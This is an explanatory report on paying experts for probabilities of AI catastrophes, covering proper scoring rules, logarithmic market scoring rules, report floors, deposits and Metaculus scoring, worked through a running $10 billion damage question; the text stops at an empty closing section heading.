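# Paying experts for probabilities of AI risks: proper scoring rules and prediction markets with bounded loss

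## Why pay for probabilities of AI risks

Eliciting a probability means getting someone to state, as a number from 0 to 100%, how likely they think an event is. A proper scoring rule is a formula that pays an expert based on the probability they stated and whether the event occurred. It is proper if experts cannot raise their average payment by stating a probability other than the one they believe. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event occurs, and the price serves as a shared estimate of its probability. A market scoring rule combines the two methods, and whoever funds one can cap its total cost in advance.

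Meteorologists, statisticians and economists developed these tools for questions about rain, elections and sales figures. Regulators, insurers and funders now want probabilities for harms from AI, but the tools suit those questions less well. The sponsor is whoever asks the question and funds the payments. The expert is any person or AI system that answers with a probability or trades on one. The report is the probability the expert states, which may differ from what the expert believes.

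### Who needs the number

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks, defined as risks that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Signatories of the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act commit to estimating and modeling systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. The Code does not define those methods, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, finds no consensus on what they are. A damage threshold determines which events count, but a regulator also needs a probability, or at least a range, to decide whether a given model makes such an event likely enough to justify holding the model back.

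If an insurer sells a policy that pays $10 billion if an event happens during the policy's term, the policy costs the insurer $100 million on average if the event has a 1% chance of happening, and $10 million if the chance is 0.1%. Similarly, a foundation might consider a safeguard that would halve the chance of a $10 billion loss. The safeguard would prevent $50 million in damage on average if the chance was originally 1%, and $5 million if it was 0.1%.

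Engineers in older industries can often calculate the probability of an accident by combining the probabilities of the smaller failures that lead to it. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, did this for nuclear reactors. Jackson and colleagues argue that this method works poorly for AI because it assumes that analysts can list the ways a system fails, and general-purpose systems in open-ended settings can fail in ways nobody listed. Benchmarks indicate what a model can do, but not how often people will use it to cause harm. Incident records often leave out what the AI system contributed. Much of the risk therefore has to be estimated by expert judgment, which Jackson and colleagues describe as slow and expensive to collect, prone to bias, and dependent on the test results and incidents available to the experts.

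### What an unpaid opinion is worth

An expert who answers for free loses nothing by answering badly. *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) describes the usual worry about surveys, that respondents with no stake in the answer may pay little attention, make careless errors or answer strategically. In a survey on AI risk, an employee of an AI company may prefer to give a low number, a campaigner for regulation a high one, and a consultant whichever number makes the consultant sound most confident. The survey's sponsor sees only the numbers and may not be able to detect these motives.

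There is some evidence that paying people brings their stated beliefs closer to their real ones. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues found that small payments for correct answers, and for answering "don't know", sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on partisan factual questions. They interpret this to mean that some of the disagreement in ordinary polls doesn't reflect different beliefs.

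Bloom and colleagues ran a much larger test, using actual forecasts. Over ten survey waves between 2019 and 2024, they asked 6,594 American firms to predict their own revenue for the next quarter and checked the answers against a payments company's records. Only 18% of the forecasts came within 10% of actual revenue, and the average forecast was 16% too optimistic. In some waves, the researchers randomised the reward for landing within that 10% band, up to $400. At $400, average optimism fell by around three quarters, so firms could drop much of it when money was at stake. But accuracy barely improved. Each extra $100 raised the share of forecasts within the band by 0.9 percentage points, and this gain had vanished by later waves.

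In his lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods* (2026), the economist P. J. Healy discusses this experiment and asks what a reward for landing within 10% elicits. A firm that wants the money should name the figure it thinks most likely to land within 10% of the result, which may differ from its average expectation. Some of the fall in optimism may therefore come from how the reward is designed.

Healy lists studies on both sides of the wider dispute over whether payment helps. Without payment, people drift towards default answers such as 50% or 100%, which would be badly wrong for a risk near 1%. But several experiments found that paying had no benefit or did some harm. In one, unpaid people more often gave probabilities for an event and its opposite that added up to 100%. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) conclude that payment methods with strong theoretical guarantees but complicated rules do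 not systematically beat simply asking. Burdea and Woon (2022) suggest, from online experiments, that the quality of an answer may depend less on those guarantees than on whether people understand the task and make an effort. Healy sums up the advice of a 2022 paper by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson as "pay but don't explain".

None of these experiments involved forecasts of rare disasters years away, so their results may not apply to AI risk. They do suggest that payment helps most against deliberate slant, which is a real danger here, and that it will not give experts knowledge they lack.

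### Tying the money to the outcome

A flat fee gives an expert no financial incentive to be honest. A consultant who is paid $50 for any answer earns as much for a convenient 0% as for an honest 1%. To reward honesty, the payment has to depend on something that the expert does not control and that the sponsor can check later. The obvious candidate is whether the event happens.

This report's running example is the question "Will an AI system cause an event doing at least $10 billion of damage before 2031?" Its outcome list, the set of possible answers, is yes and no. In the example, the sponsor starts from a probability of 1% for yes, a figure invented to keep the arithmetic easy and not an estimate of the real risk. Resolution is the decision, by a stated rule or a named judge, on which outcome occurred. For this question, the rule would have to specify whose damage estimate counts and what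 it takes for an AI system to have "caused" an event that people also contributed to.

Even a payment that depends on the outcome can reward the wrong report. Suppose a sponsor pays $100 times the probability the expert gave to the outcome that occurs. An expert who believes a catastrophe has a 1% chance, and reports 1%, will receive $1 if it happens and $99 if it doesn't. Weighted by the expert's own probabilities, the expected payment is 0.01 × $1 + 0.99 × $99, or $98.02. Reporting zero would pay nothing if the catastrophe happens and $100 if it doesn't, for an expected payment of $99, which is 98 cents more. Proper scoring rules use a different formula that removes this incentive.

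One of these formulas, the logarithmic rule, scales all payments by a single number, conventionally called b, which is $100 in the running example. With a larger b, the expert can win or lose more from the same change of report, and so has more reason to do some research first. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats b as the price the sponsor pays for information, which should be higher for more important questions. By that standard, $100 is far too little for a question about $10 billion of damage, and a real sponsor would probably choose a much larger sum.

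All of this assumes that experts are risk-neutral, meaning that they try to maximise their expected payment. A 1% chance of $100 is worth exactly $1 to a risk-neutral person. Many people would accept less than that to avoid the uncertainty, and proper scoring rules typically do not produce accurate assessments from such people, according to *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (2016). Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, regards this as a minor problem in practice. He notes that the sponsor can in theory address it by paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, so that a better score raises the chance of winning rather than the size of the prize.

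### Three conditions

Risk neutrality describes the expert. The standard theory also makes three demands on the question and on the world in which it resolves.

1. Exactly one outcome on the list occurs.
2. The sponsor can observe which one it was.
3. The money can still reach the expert, and the expert still values it.

A yes-or-no question meets the first condition almost automatically, since "no" covers everything that "yes" leaves out. A sponsor who wants more detail may write a list of answers that fails it. For example, the list "cyberattack, engineered pathogen, financial crash" has no entry for other kinds of disaster, and two of its entries would be true if a cyberattack set off a financial crash.

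The outcome of the running question is hard to observe, because damage estimates differ and an AI system's role may stay in dispute for years. For some questions, only the respondent can ever observe the answer. *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) gives the example of asking people whether they are happy. In such cases, peer-based payment can reward experts based on other experts' reports instead of an observed outcome, but it requires its own assumptions.

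The last condition is rarely a problem in weather forecasting, because a forecaster can spend a bonus equally well on a wet day or a dry one. An event that did $10 billion of damage would also leave banks, courts and most experts in place, which is one reason to use that sum in the example, but an event that killed most people would not. The condition can also fail to a lesser degree in smaller disasters. An expert whose savings are in AI companies may need money more after a disaster than without one, and may then treat the payment partly as insurance.

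The "loss" in "bounded loss" is the money the sponsor can lose on the payments, not the harm the event could do. With b = $100 and a starting probability of 1%, a market scoring rule built on the logarithmic rule can cost the sponsor at most about $461, however many experts take part and whatever they report. This cap is the same whether the event would do $10 billion of damage or a thousand times as much. A lower starting probability raises the cap, to about $691 at 0.1%.

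### From rain to markets

The theory began as a response to forecasters gaming their scores. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950) complained that scoring systems led forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because working out what would score well was often easier than working out the weather. Brier proposed that they state probabilities over classes of weather that were mutually exclusive and exhaustive (the first condition above), and that they be scored by squared error, from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. Ten sample forecasts of rain scored 0.19. Always forecasting a 30% chance, the rate at which it rained, would have scored 0.42.

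Brier wrote that a forecaster who claimed certainty without the skill to back it was "fooling nobody but himself". Forecasters who gave honest probabilities could still be inaccurate. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained on only half the occasions when the forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. The lecture was published in 1952 and reprinted in a later collection as Good (1992), *Rational Decisions*. Good's stated aim was to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, John McCarthy was the first to state clearly what makes a rule proper, in 1956.

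In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he gives his actual subjective probabilities. McCarthy had also wanted the weatherman to run whatever costly experiments the client would have chosen to run. The solution amounted to selling the weatherman the client's business, together with a fair side bet on the weather. For AI risk, getting experts to investigate matters at least as much as getting them to be honest, since an expert's honest first guess about a $10 billion event may not be worth much.

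By the 1970s, researchers in meteorology, economics and psychology were using proper scoring rules for two purposes. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) quotes Matheson and Winkler's 1976 statement that the rules encourage careful and honest assessments beforehand and measure afterwards how good the assessments were. Public forecasting sites now use the rules for the second purpose. Waghmare and Ziegel note that Good Judgment Open evaluates its forecasters with Brier's score and Metaculus with the logarithmic score.

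A scoring rule still deals with one expert at a time. A sponsor who asks ten experts about the running question may get ten numbers, with no agreed way to merge them. Hanson reviews the literature on merging and finds it mostly discouraging, because some sets of reasonable-looking requirements can be met only by adopting one expert's numbers and ignoring everyone else's. Ordinary prediction markets produce a single number, which is sometimes accurate. In 451 of 596 comparisons with major opinion polls taken at the same time, the Iowa Electronic Market, where people bet on US presidential elections, came closer to the result.

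But a market needs people on both sides of each trade. If one engineer knows something about a particular failure and everyone else knows they don't, nobody will bet against the engineer, and the information stays private. Traders who care only about money have a further reason to stay away, since one trader's gain is another's loss.

In Hanson's 2003 market scoring rule, experts take turns using a single scoring rule. Anyone may replace the current report with a new one if they agree to pay the previous expert what the scoring rule owes. With only one participant, this is an ordinary scoring rule, so a lone engineer still has a reason to report. With many, it works as an automated market maker, a program always ready to trade at its quoted price. Because each expert pays the one before, the sponsor pays only the last. Hanson showed that the sponsor's expected loss depends on how much more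 informative the last report is than the first, not on how many people take part.

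## Proper scoring rules: paying one expert

Experts' incentives depend on the scoring formula, whether they report alone or take turns in a market scoring rule. The common formulas differ greatly for probabilities near zero.

Suppose an expert believes that an event has probability p and reports r. Under a proper scoring rule, no report earns more on average than the honest one, r = p. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper if every other report earns less on average. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because it is the same for every report.

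### The formulas

Hanson's *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) states the classic rules with two constants, a and b. In the table, x is the probability the expert gave to the outcome that occurred, and Q is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities the expert reported.

| Rule | Payment |
| --- | --- |
| Logarithmic | a + b ln(x) |
| Quadratic | a + b(x − Q/2) |
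| Spherical | a + bx/√Q |

The constant a doesn't affect which report is best, because the expert cannot change it. This holds even if the sponsor sets a different constant for each outcome. The constant mainly serves to turn fines into payments. With b = $100, an expert who reports a 1% chance of catastrophe has a logarithmic term of −$461 if the catastrophe happens and −$1 if it doesn't. Adding a constant of $500 makes the payments $39 and $499.

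On a yes-or-no question, setting a to b/2 turns the quadratic payment into b × (1 − squared error), where the squared error is (1 − x)². Brier's original score and Gneiting and Raftery's version add the squared errors on "yes" and "no", so their penalties are twice as large.

### Why honesty pays best

For the logarithmic rule, the proof takes a few lines. An expert who believes that yes has probability p, and reports r, has an expected payment of

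a + b[p ln(r) + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)].

As r rises, this changes at the rate

b[p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r)] = b(p − r)/[r(1 − r)].

The denominator is positive for every r between 0 and 1, so as r increases, the expected payment rises to a single peak at r = p and then falls. An expert who is certain of "no" expects a payment of a + b ln(1 − r), which is highest at r = 0. By the same reasoning, the expected payment for an expert who is certain of "yes" is highest at r = 1. The rule is therefore strictly proper.

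In the running example, b = $100 and the expert believes the probability is 1%. Reporting 0.5% instead lowers the expert's expected payment by 19 cents, and reporting 2% lowers it by 31 cents.

### The curve behind every proper rule

Infinitely many scoring rules are strictly proper. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that each comes from a convex, or bowl-shaped, curve. McCarthy had stated a version of the result in 1956, and Gneiting and Raftery prove it rigorously.

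*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) represents a proper scoring rule as a bowl-shaped curve above a horizontal axis that shows the probability of yes, from 0 to 1. When the expert reports r, a straight line touching the underside of the curve at r determines the payments. The line's height at 1 is the payment if the answer is yes, and its height at 0 is the payment if the answer is no.

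An expert who believes the probability is p expects an average of those two payments, weighted by p and 1 − p, which is the ruler's height above p. If the expert reports p, the ruler touches the curve at that point. Because the curve bends upward, any other report puts the ruler below the curve there, and the gap is what the expert loses on average. The expert therefore expects the highest payment from reporting honestly.

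Conversely, under any proper rule, the honest expert's expected payment is a convex function of p. For any fixed report, the expected payment is a straight line in p. An honest report gives the highest expected payment at every p, so the honest expert's expected payment is the maximum of these lines, which is convex.

If G is the curve and G′ its slope, a report of r pays G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) for yes and G(r) − rG′(r) for no. Setting G(r) = b[r ln(r) + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)] gives payments of b ln(r) and b ln(1 − r), which is the logarithmic rule. The parabola G(r) = −br(1 − r) gives the quadratic rule, apart from the constant. If the curve has a straight stretch, the rule is proper but not strictly proper, because the tangent line is the same along the whole stretch and an expert whose belief lies there can report any other probability in it without lowering the expected payment.

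### What a wrong report costs

The gap between ruler and curve has a simple formula for both of the main rules. Under the logarithmic rule, subtracting the expected payment for reporting r from the expected payment for reporting p leaves

b[p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))].

The part in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Under the quadratic rule, the expected squared error of a report r is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which simplifies to (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on the report, so reporting r instead of p lowers the expert's expected payment by b(r − p)².

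The two formulas treat rare events very differently. The table shows the average cost of misreporting when b is $1,000.

| Belief | Report | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | $6.74 | $0.08 | $0.04 |
| 1% | 0.1% | $14.07 | $0.08 | $0.04 |
| 1% | 0% | unlimited | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| 50% | 50.9% | $0.16 | $0.08 | $0.11 |

Under the quadratic rule, only the distance between the two numbers matters. Confusing 0.1% with 1% costs the same 8 cents as confusing 50% with 50.9%, because both errors are 0.9 percentage points. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains the pattern by the curvature of G, which determines how much a small error costs. With b = 1, the quadratic curve has a curvature of 2 everywhere. The logarithmic curve has a curvature of 1/[p(1 − p)], which is 4 at 50% and about 1,000 at 0.1%. The spherical curve has its greatest curvature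 at 50%, so that rule suits questions with probabilities near 50%.

Eight cents is almost no incentive for accuracy on a question about an AI catastrophe, where the expected damage is ten times higher at 1% than at 0.1%. Under the quadratic rule, an AI company's employee who believes the probability is 1% but would rather report zero can do so and give up only ten cents. To make the first error in the table cost $6.74, the sponsor would have to raise the quadratic rule's b to about $83,000. An expert who reported 0.1% would then be fined about $83,000 if the catastrophe happened, compared with $6,900 under the logarithmic rule. Neyman recommends the logarithmic rule when the sponsor wants to tell very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

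Even so, $6.74 is not much, and a serious sponsor would need a b far above $1,000. The logarithmic incentive also comes almost entirely from the unlikely outcome. An expert who believes 1% and reports 0.1% gains about $9 if nothing happens and loses about $2,300 if the catastrophe comes. By the expert's own estimate, the false report has a 99% chance of earning more than the honest one. The rule keeps such an expert honest only if the expert takes the 1% chance seriously and the sponsor can still settle up after a catastrophe.

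Gneiting and Raftery describe another way to compare the rules, based on Mark Schervish's 1989 work. A regulator might hold back a model if the probability of disaster exceeds some threshold. Every well-behaved proper rule amounts to a weighted sum of the losses from decisions like this one, over all thresholds. The quadratic rule weights all thresholds equally, so those between 0.1% and 1% get less than 1% of the total weight. The logarithmic rule weights a threshold t by 1/[t(1 − t)], so the band from 0.1% to 1% gets as much weight as the band from 50% to 91%.

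A sponsor could also draw a new curve that bends most sharply near the probability at which its decision would change. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trains AI forecasters on five proper rules, including Beta(2,8), which is more sensitive at low probabilities than at high ones.

Researchers who forecast other rare events have mostly preferred the logarithmic rule. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that squared error can rank a forecaster who puts a risk near zero above one who estimates it reasonably well. If the true chance is 0.1%, for example, a report of zero has a better expected quadratic score than a report of 0.3%. The objection concerns ranking imperfect experts, since the honest report still has the best expected score. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) prefers the logarithmic rule for seasonal forecasts of drought in the UK. *Ranking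 earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) allows that the quadratic rule may suit problems where overconfidence is less dangerous, but forecasting AI catastrophes is hardly one of them.

### Floors on reports

The logarithmic penalty has no limit because ln(r) falls without bound as r approaches zero. An expert who reports 0% for something that then happens owes an infinite sum. Sponsors therefore set a floor on the probabilities experts can report. With a floor of 0.01%, the logarithmic term cannot fall below b × ln(0.0001), or about −9.21b, which is −$921 when b is $100. With a floor of 0.1%, the limit is about −6.91b.

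The simplest way to set a floor is to refuse reports below 0.01% or above 99.99%. Experts whose beliefs lie inside that range still do best by reporting them, but an expert who believes 0.001% does best by reporting 0.01%, the nearest number allowed. The sponsor then can't tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10,000, although the expected damage from a $10 billion event is $100,000 in the first case and $1 million in the second.

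Some designers instead accept any report but calculate the payment as if the expert had given the actual outcome at least the floor probability. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a 0.1% floor of this kind in one version of the rewards for training an AI forecaster, and they prove that the floored rule is no longer proper. Once the report is below the floor, lowering it further costs the expert nothing if the event happens and earns slightly more if it doesn't, so an expert whose belief is below the floor should report zero. With b = $1,000, an expert who believes 0.05% gains 50 cents on average by reporting zero instead.

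Experts whose beliefs are somewhat above the floor also have an incentive to misreport. By the same arithmetic, an expert who believes the probability is 0.2% expects 61 cents more from reporting zero than from reporting 0.2%, and an honest report pays more on average only for beliefs above roughly 2.7 times the floor. Refusing low reports is clearly the better design. Ye and colleagues avoid the problem in their main experiments by using the quadratic rule, which needs no floor.

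Mistakes in resolution also distort very small reports. Suppose the judge has a 1% chance of getting the answer wrong, whether or not the event happens. An expert who believes the event has a 0.1% chance should expect the question to resolve yes with a 1.1% chance, and a proper rule rewards reporting 1.1%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that when some questions resolve wrongly, keeping reports away from the extremes can earn a better logarithmic score than reporting the true probability. For AI risks, where the cause of an event may be disputed, a report of 1% could therefore partly reflect doubts about the judge.

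### Three or more outcomes

The logarithmic payment depends only on the probability the expert gave to the outcome that occurred. With three or more possible outcomes, no other strictly proper rule has this property.

To see why, suppose that the payment is a smooth function f(x) of that one probability. An honest expert must have nothing to gain by shifting a little probability from one outcome to another. If the expert believes the two outcomes have probabilities p and q, this requires p × f′(p) = q × f′(q), where f′ is the slope of f. When there is a third outcome, its probability can change to let q vary while p stays fixed, so x × f′(x) must have the same value for every x. If that value is b, then f′(x) = b/x, and f(x) must have the form a + b ln(x). With only two outcomes, q is always 1 − p and cannot vary separately, so many other functions also satisfy the condition.

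With three outcomes, the quadratic rule's payment also depends on how the expert divided probability among the outcomes that didn't occur. Suppose the outcomes are "no catastrophe", "cyberattack" and "other catastrophe", and a cyberattack occurs. Two experts gave it 10%, but the first gave 80% to "no catastrophe" and 10% to "other catastrophe", while the second gave 45% to each. With b = $1,000, the quadratic rule pays the second expert $122.50 more than the first. The logarithmic rule pays them the same amount.

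How desirable that is depends on the question. Gneiting and Raftery quote the statistician José Bernardo's view that only the probability near the true value should count, and note that atmospheric scientists have argued for rules that give credit for near misses. If the outcomes were ranges of damage, an expert who had put most of the probability on $5 billion to $10 billion would get no credit from the logarithmic rule for coming close if the damage was $11 billion. But the rule makes records easy to read. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out that an expert's logarithmic scores on several independent questions add up to the logarithm of the probability the expert gave to the combination of outcomes that occurred.

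### Paying for research

Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, ask which scoring rules give an expert the most reason to learn more before reporting. In their model, a coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, and the expert starts out thinking every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The sponsor will pay the expert for reporting a probability that the coin lands heads on one future flip. Before reporting, the expert can flip the same coin any number of times, at a cost of c per flip. After k heads in n flips, the expert's probability of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

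Each flip moves this belief a little up or down. Because G curves upward, its average value after the move is higher than its value before. The difference is what the flip is worth to the expert, and it is larger where G curves more sharply. Neyman and colleagues show that, if the coin's true chance of heads is t, the expert stops after about √(t(1 − t)G″(t)/2c) flips, where G″ is the curvature.

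For the logarithmic rule, t cancels out, leaving √(b/2c). With b = $1,000 and flips at a tenth of a cent, the expert makes about 700 flips whatever the coin's bias. Under the quadratic rule, the expert makes about 500 flips of a fair coin but about 100 of a coin that lands heads 1% of the time. These figures are approximate and become more accurate as flips get cheaper, but the quadratic rule clearly gives experts less reason to study rare events.

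To compare rules fairly, Neyman and colleagues scale them so that a perfectly informed expert would expect the same payment under each. When each flip costs the expert little, the expert's average error is about 7% larger under the quadratic rule than under the logarithmic rule, and 14% larger under the spherical rule. They also find the rule that minimizes average error, and the logarithmic rule's error is only about 3% larger than that minimum. If the sponsor worries mainly about very large errors, the quadratic rule and then the spherical rule do better, because they shift the expert's effort towards probabilities in the middle of the range.

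Under any of these rules, the average error is inversely proportional to the fourth root of c, so a sponsor who wants to halve it must multiply the payments by 16.

The model fits weather forecasting fairly well, because forecasters can run the same simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions, and each run works like a coin flip. But research on AI catastrophes rarely comes in equal, independent pieces. An expert may learn a great deal from one safety evaluation, while the next ten may all miss the same problem.

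A sponsor can do better still by giving up strict properness, if the payments are capped and the sponsor knows in advance what research the expert could do. Wang and Yu present a result in which the best curve is a V with its point at the starting probability. For a start of 1% and a cap of $1,000, an expert who answers "more than 1%" gets $1,000 if the event happens and $495 if it doesn't. An expert who answers "less than 1%" gets nothing if the event happens and $505 if it doesn't. These payments give the expert a strong reason to find out whether the probability is above or below 1%, but no reason to report how far it is from 1%. That may be enough for a regulator with a fixed threshold, but an insurer setting a price would also need to know how far.

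### How Metaculus applies the logarithmic rule

According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the forecasting site's Baseline score rescales the logarithmic rule so that a report of 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast would earn 100. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ x), where x is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The site accepts only reports between 0.1% and 99.9%, so scores range from −897 to 99.9.

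If the running question were on the site and resolved no, a forecaster who had always reported 1% would score 98.6, and one who had always reported 0.1% would score 99.9. If it resolved yes, they would score −564 and −897. A single "no" is therefore almost useless for judging which of them had the better estimate.

Metaculus also calculates a Peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question. The Peer scores on any question add up to zero.

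Both scores are averages over the whole period a question is scheduled to stay open. This matters for questions of the form "before 2031", which can resolve yes on any day but can resolve no only at the end. If the average covered only the days before resolution, the first few reports would count for much more after an early yes than after a no, when they would be averaged with several years of later reports. Forecasters could then gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus removes this incentive by scoring each day between an early resolution and the scheduled close as zero.

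The guarantee of honesty is weaker when money is involved. Metaculus divides tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total Peer score, and calls this method "effectively proper" for the top quarter of forecasters if the tournament has enough independent questions.

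## Market scoring rules: many experts revising one estimate in turn

A sponsor who offers each of ten experts a separate logarithmic rule gets honest probabilities but may pay ten times for the same information. Suppose b is $100, the sponsor pays each expert for improving on a starting estimate of 1%, and all ten have read the same safety evaluation and report 4%. If the catastrophe happens, each expert earns 100 × ln(0.04/0.01), or $138.63. The sponsor owes $1,386 in total for an estimate that any one of them could have supplied. Conitzer (2009), in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, points out this repeated payment. An expert with evidence that nobody else has may also earn no more than each expert who repeats a shared finding.

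### Why averaging goes wrong

The sponsor also has to combine the answers into one number, and the obvious method, averaging, can produce a view that none of the experts holds. Suppose one expert gives a cyberattack and a financial crash a 10% chance each, another gives them 30% each, and both consider the events independent. The chance of both happening is then 1% for the first expert and 9% for the second, which averages to 5%. But the average chance of each event is 20%, so if the events were independent, the chance of both happening would be only 4%. The averages therefore imply that the events are linked, which both experts reject.

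Averaging also mishandles new evidence, because the result depends on whether the sponsor averages before or after the evidence is taken into account. Suppose two experts put the running question at 1% and 10%, and then learn of an incident that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, their estimates rise to about 9% and 53%, which average 31%. If the sponsor averages the original estimates first, getting 5.5%, and then applies Bayes' rule, the result is 37%.

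Hanson, citing Genest and Zidek's 1986 review *Combining Probability Distributions*, describes the general problem as a conflict between three natural conditions. First, a merging method should preserve any independence that all the experts agree on. Second, it should give the same answer whether the sponsor merges before or after new evidence arrives. Third, it should give the same answer whether the sponsor simplifies the outcome list before or after merging. Any method that meets two of these conditions must copy one expert's numbers. Plain averaging meets only the third.

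Combining experts' probabilities is difficult partly because a probability doesn't show the evidence behind it. If two experts each move from 1% to 2% after reading the same paper, the combined estimate should be 2%. If they each move that far because of independent evidence, it should be about 4%. No formula that uses only the two numbers can distinguish these cases.

In a betting market, experts can infer this from the price. But ordinary markets fail when only one person has any information, and Hanson adds that traders must coordinate on when to trade. People are also reluctant to leave offers standing, because someone who has just seen the news can accept an old offer before it is withdrawn. A question about AI damage that stays open for years might attract very few offers.

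### Replacing the current report

A market scoring rule works as follows.

1. The sponsor picks a proper scoring rule and publishes a starting report, which is 1% in the running example.
2. Any expert may replace the current report at any time, after posting a deposit. Everyone can see the new report.
3. This continues until the question closes. Experts may come back as often as they like.
4. At resolution, each expert receives the score of their new report minus the score of the report it replaced. If the difference is negative, the expert owes that amount.

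Under the logarithmic rule, the payment is b × ln(new/old), where "new" and "old" are the probabilities that the two reports gave to the outcome that occurred. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) describes each expert as buying out the previous prediction, and traces the repeated use of a scoring rule to McKelvey and Page in 1990.

An expert who reports only once has no influence over the old report's score. Subtracting it is like changing the constant in an ordinary scoring rule, which never affects which report is best. Honesty therefore remains the best policy. (An expert who plans to return can sometimes gain by delaying or misleading the others.)

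An expert who honestly revises the current report expects to gain b times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their belief and that report. A lone expert would expect to lose the same amount by submitting that report instead of their belief. The gain is positive whenever the expert disagrees with the current report, and an expert who agrees can leave it unchanged and risk nothing.

The payments largely cancel. If the starting report scores s₀ and three later reports score s₁, s₂ and s₃, the experts together receive

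(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + (s₃ − s₂) = s₃ − s₀.

The sponsor therefore pays only for the move from the first report to the last, however many experts contributed to it. If ten experts share the same evidence, the first moves the report to 4% and the other nine have nothing to correct. The sponsor then owes $138.63 if the catastrophe happens, a tenth of what it would owe if it paid each expert under a separate scoring rule.

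*An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2017) shows that a sponsor must pay each expert the new score minus the old one if honesty is to maximise the expected payment and nobody is to gain by splitting one revision into several. It also proves that no revision can guarantee a profit. If one report scored higher than another under every outcome, an expert who believed the lower-scoring report would do better by submitting the other, so the rule would not reward honesty.

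### Three experts on the running question

Suppose b is $100 and the sponsor's starting estimate is 1%. Three experts in turn report what they believe: 0.5%, 4% and 2%. The table gives each expert's payment and the average gain the expert expects, with the sponsor's result in the last row.

| Who | Change of report | Event occurs | Event doesn't occur | Expert's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
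| Expert A | 1% to 0.5% | −$69.31 | +$0.50 | $0.15 |
| Expert B | 0.5% to 4% | +$207.94 | −$3.58 | $4.88 |
| Expert C | 4% to 2% | −$69.31 | +$2.06 | $0.63 |
| Sponsor | 1% to 2% | −$69.31 | +$1.02 | – |

If the event occurs, B's $207.94 comes in equal parts from A, C and the sponsor. C loses money because C's 2% replaced a better report of 4%, even though 2% was better than the sponsor's original 1%. If a fourth expert had moved the report back to 1%, the sponsor would have paid nothing whether or not the event occurred, and money would have passed only between the four experts.

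A sponsor who accepts the final 2% as correct expects to pay 39 cents on average for all three opinions. The experts' expected gains are also small, and $4.88 is too little to pay for a week's research. Raising b multiplies every figure in the table.

### Deposits

Experts who owe money may refuse to pay or may not have it. Someone could make a reckless revision, collect if it turned out well and disappear if it didn't. Hanson therefore requires each expert to deposit the most they could lose, which in the example is $69.31 for A, $3.58 for B and $69.31 for C.

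For rare events, people who want to lower the estimate have to deposit much more than people who want to raise it. A has to deposit $69.31, possibly until the end of 2030, for the chance to win 50 cents. At 4% interest, the same money would earn $2.77 a year in a bank. Hanson suggests making deposits and payments in an asset that earns a return, such as shares in a stock index fund, so that experts don't lose the return by taking part.

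The imbalance also affects how far an expert with little money can move the estimate. A $10 deposit can raise it from 1% to 10.4%, but can lower it only to 0.90%. An estimate could stay too high just because the sceptics ran out of money. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* finds that under a generalisation of the logarithmic rule, two traders with the same beliefs can together move the price as far as one trader with their combined budget, so sceptics can pool their influence without coordinating. The quadratic rule lacks this property. Under the logarithmic rule, seven sceptics with $10 each could bring the estimate down from 1% to about 0.5%.

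*Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) proposes a variant in which experts deposit their whole budget and state their belief, and the mechanism moves the public estimate part of the way towards that belief. Experts do best by declaring both their budget and their belief truthfully. Later experts can then work out what an earlier expert believed, even if that expert's budget was too small to move the estimate much.

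Experts who revise more than once shouldn't always need a fresh deposit. If B and C were the same person, the two revisions together would earn $138.63 if the event occurred and lose $1.52 if it didn't. A deposit of $1.52 would cover both, whereas two separate people would have to deposit $72.89 between them. Hanson argues that demanding new cash for every revision would discourage small corrections.

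### Whose opinion is the last report?

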